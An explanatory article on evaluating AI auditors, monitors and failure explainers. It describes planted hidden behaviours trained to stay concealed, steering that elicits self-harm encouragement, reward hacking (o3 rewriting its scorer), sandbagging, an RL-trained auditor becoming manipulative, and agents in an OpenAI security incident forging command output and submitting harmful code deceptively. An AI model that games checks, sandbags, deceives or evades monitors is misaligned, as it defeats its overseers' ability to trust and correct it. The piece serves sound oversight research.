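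A Petri score also depends on what the auditor knows. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding tasks with four pairings of auditor and target, usually with 20 conversations for each pairing and condition. One behaviour they studied was *reward hacking*, which here means that the target uses an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible task. The judges scored it from 1 to 10.

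Some auditors received a real codebase as inspiration for their scenarios. With the codebase, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, and stayed near the minimum in the other two. Other auditors received transcripts of the target's attempts at a related benchmark, and scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

Most of the increase remained when the researchers gave auditors only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, with no transcripts. The auditors had probably gained more from a clear account of how to set up an impossible task than from information about the target. Neither resource consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

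The targets were the same models throughout, so a Petri score can't be read as a failure rate, and a comparison between two models means little unless the auditor had the same setup for both. It is also unclear which score is more accurate. The codebase may have made the scenarios more like real work, in which the target rarely cheats, or it may have limited the auditor to scenarios that gave the target little reason to cheat. Meridian Labs offers an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside its real software, with its real system prompt and tools, so the auditor has less to invent.

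### Searching for rare failures

An auditor can ask good questions and still miss a failure that appears in one reply out of a thousand. Bloom, a companion to Petri, tests a single behaviour in depth. Given a short description, it works out what the behaviour involves, invents scenarios, holds the conversations and scores them. Bloom samples the target's replies in the ordinary way, so it needs many attempts to find rare failures. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds two ways to find them sooner. The auditor revises its strategy after seeing which earlier conversations scored highest, and the software steers the target's choice of words.

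For the steering, the software computes two probabilities for each possible next token. One, *p*, is the target's ordinary probability. The other, *q*, comes from the same model after a prompt that asks for the behaviour. The software then samples each token in proportion to

*p* × *q*^β

where β sets the strength of the steering, and 0 leaves the target unchanged. One of the behaviours in the study is a harmless quirk once seen in ChatGPT, which brought up goblins in unrelated conversations. Suppose the next word can only be "tea" or "goblins".

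| Next word | Ordinary probability *p* | Prompted probability *q* | Sampled with β = 1 | Sampled with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 95% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| goblins | 5% | 90% | 32% | 81% |

A token is likely to be chosen only if both versions of the model give it some probability. The software also excludes tokens that the ordinary target would almost never produce, so the results should still be text it could plausibly write.

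Skapars and Manino tested four small open models on eight behaviours. With the same computing time, their method scored higher than Bloom in 30 of the 32 model-behaviour pairs. The average score for Qwen3.5-4B encouraging self-harm rose from 51 to 100 per cent of the maximum. Most of the increase came from steering, which reached 99.5 per cent alone, compared with 66.2 per cent for the revised strategy alone.

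The search method also changed which models looked safe. Under Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B appeared more than 30 points safer than Llama 3.2 3B on self-harm, dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions, but the two were equally bad under the stronger search.

These percentages measure how strongly the judge thought a behaviour was present in the best conversation found for each scenario, not how often users would encounter it. The researchers counted how many ordinary replies it took to match the score of one steered reply in six combinations. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5, so the unsteered models produce comparable failures, though not the same replies. The score is a poor guide to how often these failures occur, because two behaviours with similar gaps between ordinary and steered scores needed 63 and 898 replies. The same judge selected and scored the conversations,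 which probably raises the figures, although a second judge ranked the methods in much the same order.

### Measuring auditors with planted behaviours

Nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has, so a list of the faults an auditor found can't show which ones the auditor missed. Sheshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by planting known faults. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include always flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then used two methods, separately, to train each version not to admit the behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

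The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most conditions it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to ten guesses. A language model that is given a description of the behaviour planted in the target then decides whether any guess describes it. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

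The most successful tools make the target produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. In *text completion*, the target continues raw text. In *user sampling*, it writes the user's next message. In *prefilling*, it continues a reply whose first words the agent has chosen. In the better versions, a helper model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent reads all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
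|---|---|
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools, without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling, in which the target model writes the user's messages, can help the agent find behaviour that conversation misses. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely noticed anything when talking to it. With user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

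Tools that read or change activations helped on the easiest group of targets, where five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for conversation alone. On other targets, they made little difference or lowered the success rate. The agent failed in most runs on the hardest targets, whatever tool it had. These targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then gone through the stronger training against disclosing it.

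Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier than a real audit. If each successful list contains one match, a success rate of 35.5 per cent means that about one guess in 28 is correct. A developer without the answer key would have to test every guess. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, are also common enough in chatbots that an agent might guess them without much evidence.

### When evidence doesn't help the agent

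A tool can reveal a behaviour and still not help the agent find it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. This happens partly because agents use their tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent prefilled the start of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model improves results mainly because it does this work for the agent.

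Extra evidence can also distract agents from better questions. Agents that read summaries of Petri's transcripts probed the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with the model that defers to users who are wrong, where agents identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the extra tool. But on the model that withholds information to protect animals, they succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the tool. Petri ran with its default seeds, most of which concern opportunities for sabotage, so this result reflects the choice of seeds more than Petri's general ability. Steering the target towards honesty hurt performance more, because steered targets often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents then investigated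 those faults.

In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one target becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this behavior, but agents reported it as sycophancy. An explainer makes the same kind of mistake when it describes a batch of errors too generally, but the agents could have caught theirs by checking whether the target also became more enthusiastic when the user gave it nothing to agree with.

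### Planted and natural behaviours

Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. AuditBench's behaviours come from brief training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such training changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret. The best tool, text completion, found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, probably because those models had learned to continue that kind of text. A leap-day error that arises from the whole of a model's training does not come from any such set of documents. Similarly, the activation tools in the CHIVE experiments had worked on planted secrets but did not help with ordinary failures.

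Planted behaviours may also be harder to find in one respect, since models haven't been trained to hide most of their natural faults. The scheduling assistant doesn't hide its leap-day errors, so an auditor only needs to ask the right question and know the right answer. AuditBench is therefore a better test of whether an auditor can find hidden loyalties than of whether it can find everyday mistakes.

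*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that doesn't use an agent. It trains between 3 and 25 per cent of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, and it also worked on hidden behaviours that had arisen naturally in open models. But someone has to suspect the behaviour first, which agents are supposed to do themselves.

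The evidence on how well agents find natural behaviours is mostly successes, such as the whistleblowing that Petri brought out. These show that agents can find faults nobody planted, but they don't give a success rate because nobody has counted the faults that the same audits missed.

### Training auditors to investigate

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 specifically for auditing, because general-purpose models are uneven auditors. Most of the models it audited had a hidden behaviour written into their system prompt. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt at a task and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour, so what the auditor learns depends on what the score rewards.

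The first reward was Petri's measure of how concerning the transcript was, with ordinary released models as targets. The second was a yes-or-no score on targets with a planted behaviour. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Under the first reward it pressured targets to confess, and under the second it became aggressive and manipulative.

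An auditor can make a transcript more concerning by provoking the target, even if the target has no fault. A reward for the right conclusion is the same whether the auditor guessed it or ran a careful series of experiments.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This proved harder to exploit, plausibly because the judge no longer has to rate how alarming a transcript is on an absolute scale. The judge may also notice unsupported claims more easily when the other investigation tested them.

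Comparison alone did not keep false alarms down. If every training target has a planted behaviour, "this model has a hidden fault" is always true, and the auditor never has a reason to report that it found nothing. The researchers therefore made half of each training batch *calibration* examples, whose targets had no planted behaviour, and found that these were necessary for a low rate of false positives. The table shows the result after three passes through the training data, with higher values better in every row.

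| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| False positive calibration | 99.6 | not given |
| Realism | 14.0 | 13.1 |

Realism rose from 4.6, although the researchers did not reward it separately. The small model matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on the combined score. Its method also changed. Rosu and Wang had a language model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouped the summaries. The best auditor had settled on controlled experiments, varying the framing and the scenario and comparing the target's responses, much as CHIVE does with edits.

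The trained auditor also did better on AuditBench's targets, whose behaviours come from training instead of a system prompt, and with different supporting software. This is a harder test than the one it trained for, but researchers still planted the behaviours. The calibration score is similarly limited, because it shows that the auditor rarely reports problems in models where researchers planted none, but not how it would judge a released model with real but minor oddities.

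### Agents that explain circuits

Agents can investigate a model's components as well as its conversations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 and designed to explain circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. Most components in these circuits are *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already worked out which heads in GPT-2 do this and what each contributes.

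The agent receives the list of components but not their roles. In each round, it reads its latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments. It can see which tokens a head attends to, which next word a layer's activations would predict, and how the output changes when a component's activation is replaced with one from a different sentence. The agent used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 matched the descriptions to those of the human experts.

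Across six tasks from published studies, the agent looked competitive with the experts. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and requested no experiments, did too. On this measure, letting the agent choose its own experiments brought no consistent benefit.

Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the measure, including that the expert answers can be incomplete. For example, one study had labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that described this head more accurately than the experts would have received a lower score.

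The agent may also have known the answers before investigating. Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit by number and describe their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the circuit too. The agent's reports didn't reveal this, since they didn't mention recognising the task and mostly avoided the published terms. On another task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. Tong and colleagues had a similar worry, that GPT-4 might already know CLIP's faults, when they took the caption pairs out of its prompt.

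Haklay and colleagues tested how much the experiments mattered by mixing the results with scrambled versions of themselves. Accuracy held up at first but fell substantially once the scrambled part made up more than 70 per cent. Scrambling would have had little effect on an agent working purely from memory, so the agent did use the evidence. The steady accuracy at lower noise could come from memory, or the real results may still have been visible through the noise.

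Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. The agent tested its hypotheses on new sentences, for example by replacing the two people with a company and a client. The simpler system could not run such tests, which make a correct answer more trustworthy.

### Testing whether components are interchangeable

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers exchange two sets of weights separately, those that determine where a head looks (KQ) and those that determine what it passes on (OV). After each exchange, they measure how far the probabilities of the next token have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between two heads is then

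distance = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ exchange + √JSD for the OV exchange)

A good grouping puts heads that are close to each other in the same group. The *silhouette score* measures this for each head as (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.6, and a head that is closer to another group than to its own has a negative score. The table shows averages for the five tasks with published scores.

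| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Single reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems did better than chance on every task but were clearly behind the experts on most, a gap that the comparison of descriptions had partly hidden. Results varied a lot from run to run, and the agent's best grouping for the acronym task scored 0.30, well above the experts. A developer could use the test to choose among several runs without knowing the answer. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the experts' groupings.

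The test scores only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly but described every group wrongly would get full marks. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable, whatever they do. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, and the descriptions still need experiments that could prove them wrong.

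## How often model explainers report patterns that are not there

Most tests of explainers use evidence that contains a real pattern, so they measure how often a model finds it but show little about how often it invents one. To measure that, researchers need evidence that contains no pattern, or too little evidence to support one. Two groups have run such experiments, on tasks much simpler than explaining another model's failures.

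### Explaining random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain 724 series of five whole numbers. ("Idola tribus", or idols of the tribe, was the philosopher Francis Bacon's term for errors common to all people, such as supposing more order in the world than there is.) Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time. Others followed a rule except for one number, which was off by 1. In 100 series the numbers were random, and in another 100 they were random but always increased.

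Under the first prompt, each model had to "explain the regularity" in one sentence. A second version added that the model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. OpenAI's o3 graded all the answers and was told how each series had been made. For a random series, it accepted either an answer that called the series random or a rule that did not contradict any of the five numbers. The table shows the share of valid answers for the 100 fully random series.

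| Model | Asked for the regularity | Also allowed to answer "random" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| Average | 27% | 78% |

All five models correctly explained every series that had a constant step, so they could do the task. But when the prompt implied that there was a pattern, almost three-quarters of their answers about random series were wrong. One model, o3, answered that each number in the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 comes from reversing the digits of the previous one, then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This works only for the first step, where 54 reversed is 45, and 45 + 29 is 74. The next step gives 47 − 29, or 18, but the series has 24.

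Allowing the models to answer "random" removed most of these mistakes, so much of the problem came from the prompt. Gemini's score hardly changed, however. Average scores on series with simple rules stayed the same or rose slightly.

The scores also count some coincidences as correct. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 answered that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, while the second and fourth rise by 24. This rule fits all five numbers, but it predicts 72 as the sixth, and a random number from 1 to 99 would match that about one time in 99. Anyone who looks long enough can find some rule that fits five numbers, so it would be better to test the rule on the next number in the series, as with held-out data.

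When o3 graded its own 100 answers about random series, it rejected 48 of them. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 proposed patterns it could recognise as wrong. However, o3 had the information that the series was random when grading but not when writing the explanations, which makes the result less surprising. The result still suggests that checking descriptions in a fresh prompt, even with the same model, could remove many bad ones.

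Series with one number out of place were harder. Even when allowed to answer "random", the models gave valid answers for only 45 to 54 per cent of them, depending on the type of rule. For example, o3 answered that every step in the series 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 adds eight, although the last adds seven. This mistake would often be harmless in a description of errors, because a failure pattern can have exceptions, but an explainer that omits them makes the pattern look more reliable than it is.

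A model did the grading, so the percentages are approximate. In a trial on 21 descriptions, o3 gave the same grade as the researchers for 17. Three of the four disagreements did not change whether the answer counted as valid, but the trial covered only four series.

### Comparing models with people

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Mai, Shao and colleagues gave nine models three tasks from psychology and compared their answers with those of about 100 people per task. Each model answered each task 100 times.

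In the first task, participants read 39 statements about two groups of animals and chose which group a teammate should come from. The statements were favourable in 18 of 26 cases for the larger group and 9 of 13 for the smaller, which is 69 per cent for each, so they gave no reason to think either group behaves better. The second task was similar, with 24 statements about one company and 12 about another, and participants chose which company's shares to buy. In the third task, they read two stories about events that might be connected and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". In one story, an employee misses a promotion the day after a coworker and the boss exchange an unusual number of emails.

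| Task | Neutral answer | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller group of animals | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer statements | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated the connection between events | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

The models seem to have treated a larger amount of favourable evidence as stronger evidence. When Mai and colleagues gave both sides the same number of statements and the same share of favourable ones, six of eight results were between 40 and 60 per cent. The names and details of the statements therefore explain little of the preference.

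The first two tasks are weak evidence of false patterns, however, because participants had to choose a group. The team excluded answers that didn't, including any that said the groups were equally good. Choosing the larger group can also be sensible, since 69 per cent of 26 statements is a more reliable figure than 69 per cent of 13. The comparison probably also exaggerates the difference between models and people, because a model with a slight preference may choose the same group almost every time, while 100 people have different preferences that partly cancel out.

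The third task is more informative because "uncertain" was one of the possible ratings, but even here 4 isn't clearly the right answer. In the other story, the owners of an area's three construction companies stay at the same guesthouse, and then all three raise their prices. Many people would reasonably suspect an agreement. The versions in which the team changed the facts provide better evidence. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection, 6.24 for the original stories and 6.98 when records showed a direct connection. The ratings did change with the evidence, but suspicious timing alone moved the average more than four-fifths of the way from the lowest figure to the highest.

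Prompting reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the team told three open models to list other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and avoid overconfidence, their average ratings fell by 17 to 26 per cent, to 4.90, 3.80 and 3.44. Asking models to think step by step also helped, but their average rating was still 11 per cent above the human average.

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. The five models that explained number series date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the newest model in the comparison with people, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. Newer models may do better, but age alone didn't predict the results. On the stories, the much older GPT-3.5 gave an average rating of 4.44, closer to neutral than GPT-5.2's.

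### Allowing the explainer to answer "none"

We can't assume that these error rates hold for explainers that read another model's failures. Texts have far more properties than a series of five numbers, which gives an explainer more coincidences to notice. Suppose it reads 10 failures and 10 successes, and half of all texts have some irrelevant property, such as naming a day of the week. There is a 5.5 per cent chance that at least 8 of the failures have it, and the same chance that at most 2 of the successes do. Both happen about 0.3 per cent of the time, so about three in every thousand such properties would seem to separate the failures from the successes. But most methods for explaining failures test their descriptions afterwards, which neither experiment did.

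The first experiment's lesson about prompts does apply to other work, because many explainers, including those in MultiMon and AuditBench, are given instructions that assume a pattern exists. In MultiMon, GPT-4 listed failures even when the caption pairs were random. Such a list is a fine source of hypotheses if a strict test follows, but treating it as a set of findings is misleading because its length reflects the instructions.

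A better prompt states that the failures may have nothing in common, sets no minimum number of patterns and allows "none" as an answer. It can also ask the explainer to look for successes that fit each description, since these are evidence against the proposed pattern. Training can undo the benefit of such a prompt, as with the auditors that learned to produce alarming findings when rewarded for them.

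The tasks with unequal groups suggest another precaution. Developers can show the explainer equal numbers of failures and successes and have a program calculate the rates. Suppose instead that an explainer reads 24 of the scheduling assistant's failures and 12 of its successes, and two-thirds of each group mention a birthday. It sees birthdays in 16 failures and only 8 successes, although the rate is the same. A model that compares the counts would propose birthdays as a cause.

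### Running the method on shuffled data

Developers can use a *null control* to measure how often their method reports false patterns. This means running the whole method on data known to contain no pattern. The simplest way to make such data is to shuffle which items count as failures.

Suppose the scheduling assistant answered 1,000 questions and got 200 wrong. Its developers keep all the questions but label a random 200 as failures and the other 800 as successes. Nothing about a question can now predict its label except by chance. The developers then repeat every step with the same settings, from selecting examples to testing on held-out questions, and count the patterns that pass.

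In this invented example, nine patterns survive in the real run. The developers shuffle the labels ten times, and the numbers of survivors are 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 3, 1 and 3, an average of 2.1. The estimated share of false patterns in the real run is

2.1 / 9 = 0.23

So roughly two of the nine patterns may be false. The control doesn't show which ones, so the developers still need to test each pattern, for example with counterfactual edits. The estimate is also uncertain because single shuffled runs produced between zero and four patterns. The real run could easily contain no false patterns, or as many as four.

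Developers can use the same 11 runs to test whether the method found anything at all. If the real labels were no different from shuffled ones, the real run would have a one in 11 chance of producing the most patterns. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/11, or 9 per cent. Reaching 5 per cent would take 19 shuffled runs, which could cost about $3,300 at $174 each, the cost of one Insights Generator report with no spending limit.

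Repeating the whole method as a null control is worthwhile because it captures errors that a correction for multiple testing misses. For example, Insights Generator tests hypotheses on traces that overlap with those that suggested them. A null control has the same overlap, so its count includes the extra false patterns that result.

A null control, which shuffles the success and failure labels, misses false patterns that arise when a validator makes more false matches in failed traces, for example because they are longer. Shuffling spreads the long traces evenly between the two groups, so the false pattern appears only with the true labels and looks like a real discovery. A null control therefore doesn't replace human labels on traces from both groups.

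A related problem arises when traces show their outcomes, such as a failing grade at the end. The explainer can then see that some traces labeled as successes in the shuffled data are really failures, and may become more cautious than it was in the real run. This would make the count from the shuffled runs too low. Developers should remove such clues before both kinds of run.

The shuffling must also account for where the data came from. If one client's questions fail far more often than the rest, any description of that client's style will predict failure. Shuffling all the labels together breaks this link, so the description predicts failure only in the real run. Shuffling within each client preserves that client's failure rate, so a description that merely identifies the client also predicts failure in the shuffled runs. Developers can then see that they haven't found a cause beyond the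 client.

Some methods have no labels to shuffle, so they need a different control. For MultiMon, the random caption pairs are the control. An agent that questions a target model needs some targets with nothing planted in them, like those in Rosu and Wang's training data. For a counterfactual edit, developers can run the unedited prompt twice and see how often the difference between the two runs looks like an effect. Heap and colleagues used random networks as a null control for feature descriptions, and many descriptions of features in those networks still scored well.

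A method that reports nothing on data with shuffled labels may be unable to find patterns at all. Developers can check this by planting a known pattern, for example by labelling every question that mentions a birthday as a failure. A useful method should find the birthday pattern and report little or nothing when the labels are shuffled.

### False alarms when failures are rare

False patterns can also come from the cases the explainer receives. Companies now have far more agent logs than people can read, so a language model may have to decide which ones show bad behaviour. That model is called a validator here, though researchers often call it a monitor or an auditor.

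In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five such models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They used logs from *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent runs that human reviewers had labelled for the nonprofit evaluator METR. The models looked for reward hacking and *sandbagging*, where an agent deliberately does worse than it could.

At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. All of them recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its program so that every answer would pass. The models raised more false alarms as Hall and Thompson tried harder to catch every case.

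Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a company checks 100,000 logs with a model that catches 80 per cent of sandbagging and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other logs. If one log in 1,000 contains sandbagging, there are 100 real cases and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,900 harmless logs, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

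80 / (80 + 4,995) = 1.6 per cent

The table repeats the calculation for more common behaviour.

| Logs with sandbagging | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

Better detection would barely change the last row. Even if the model caught all 100 real cases, as it nearly does for reward hacking, 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At 80 per cent detection, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

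If an explainer received these 5,075 flagged logs as "failures", most of the logs it read would be harmless. It might accurately describe what they have in common, but that would be whatever confuses the validator. For instance, it might report that the agent sandbags whenever it gives up early, because the validator mistakes honest failure for sandbagging. The description could then pass a held-out test, because the same validator would make the same mistakes on the new logs.

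It would help to have a second model check the flagged logs before the explainer reads them. If the second model had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 64 real cases and about 250 false alarms would pass both checks, so 20 per cent of the remaining cases would be real. Two models that read the same confusing log probably make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller than this. People could also read a few hundred flagged logs themselves, which they couldn't do with 5,000.

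Hall and Thompson consider the models unsuitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. These estimates are most reliable when the behaviour is common. In the last row of the table, the model flags 5.08 per cent of all logs, compared with the 5 per cent it would flag if there were no sandbagging. If its true false positive rate were 4.9 per cent and the company assumed 5, the corrected estimate would be slightly below zero. With sandbagging in one log in ten, the same mistake would change the estimate only from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

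The labelled logs may also make the task look easier than it is. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. METR warns that the collection contains few natural examples of bad behaviour, with little variety among them. In METR's 2025 tests, access to the agent's written reasoning was very important for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves signs in the code. Detection may therefore be worse when an agent's reasoning isn't available.

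Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An automated system should record a refusal as missing data. Counting refusals as logs without an alarm would make the agents look better behaved than they were.

### Investigating 1,300 transcripts with agents

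METR itself relied on AI agents for a real investigation in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an unusually frank account of how well the AI assistance worked. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had exchanged.

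The team gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of further agents. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but both the transcripts and the agents' reports were hard to understand without a lot of context, so they often had to trust the agents.

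Some of the agents' errors were reports of patterns that didn't exist. One agent made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. Another searched all the transcripts for anything interesting, and many of its claims proved unsupported when checked, although it found some good examples of conflict between agents.

Other errors were omissions. An agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. A search for deception missed that agents had forged the output of some of their own commands. A later search aimed at this behaviour found 96 cases but missed several others that the researchers knew of. An agent tried to find out who had written 15 messages and succeeded for three, while a more detailed search of the same transcripts by OpenAI succeeded for six.

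The agents also misjudged what they read. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one transcript, an agent submitted harmful code with a harmless-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents in the attack had approved the submission. Neither analysis contained a plain falsehood, so a simple fact check would not have caught the problem.

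**Rare behaviour in the transcripts.** METR ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour. The instructions asked for the most relevant passages "if any", so the model could return nothing. One search, for agents that considered warning a human, returned 10 passages. The researchers judged only three to six of them to be real examples. Even if the false ones all came from different transcripts, the model wrongly flagged at most seven of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly half a per cent. That is a tenth of the false positive rate in the calculation above, but between 40 and 70 per cent of the results were still wrong because the behaviour was so rare. The researchers could read all ten passages. A search for another rare kind of message returned 351, most of which they expect are false positives.

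The most convincing checks were those with a known answer. To find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the point where each was written. It found the exact action for 93 and the probable author for six more. In an earlier version of this check, the agent missed some messages but still showed that the first set of about 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, which led OpenAI to supply the larger set.

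The researchers tested their reconstructed times in a similar way. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen the time. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covers parts of the transcripts where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

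Checks like these are harder to design for questions about motive, such as why an agent joined in or whether it meant to deceive anyone. METR expects that its agents made other errors that nobody has found, and warns that the examples they chose probably influenced the researchers' own impressions. It also can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled the researchers on purpose, since about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation also ran on that model. The researchers noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have caught any. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" in a post on X, and noted that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the ones they were studying.

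METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Better prompts helped somewhat. A null control for the whole investigation would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars more, but a control for a single search is much cheaper. Investigators could run the search on a few dozen transcripts from unrelated work, mixed with a few examples that people have confirmed. They could then roughly estimate its false positive rate from the passages it flags in the unrelated work, and its miss rate from the confirmed examples it fails to find.
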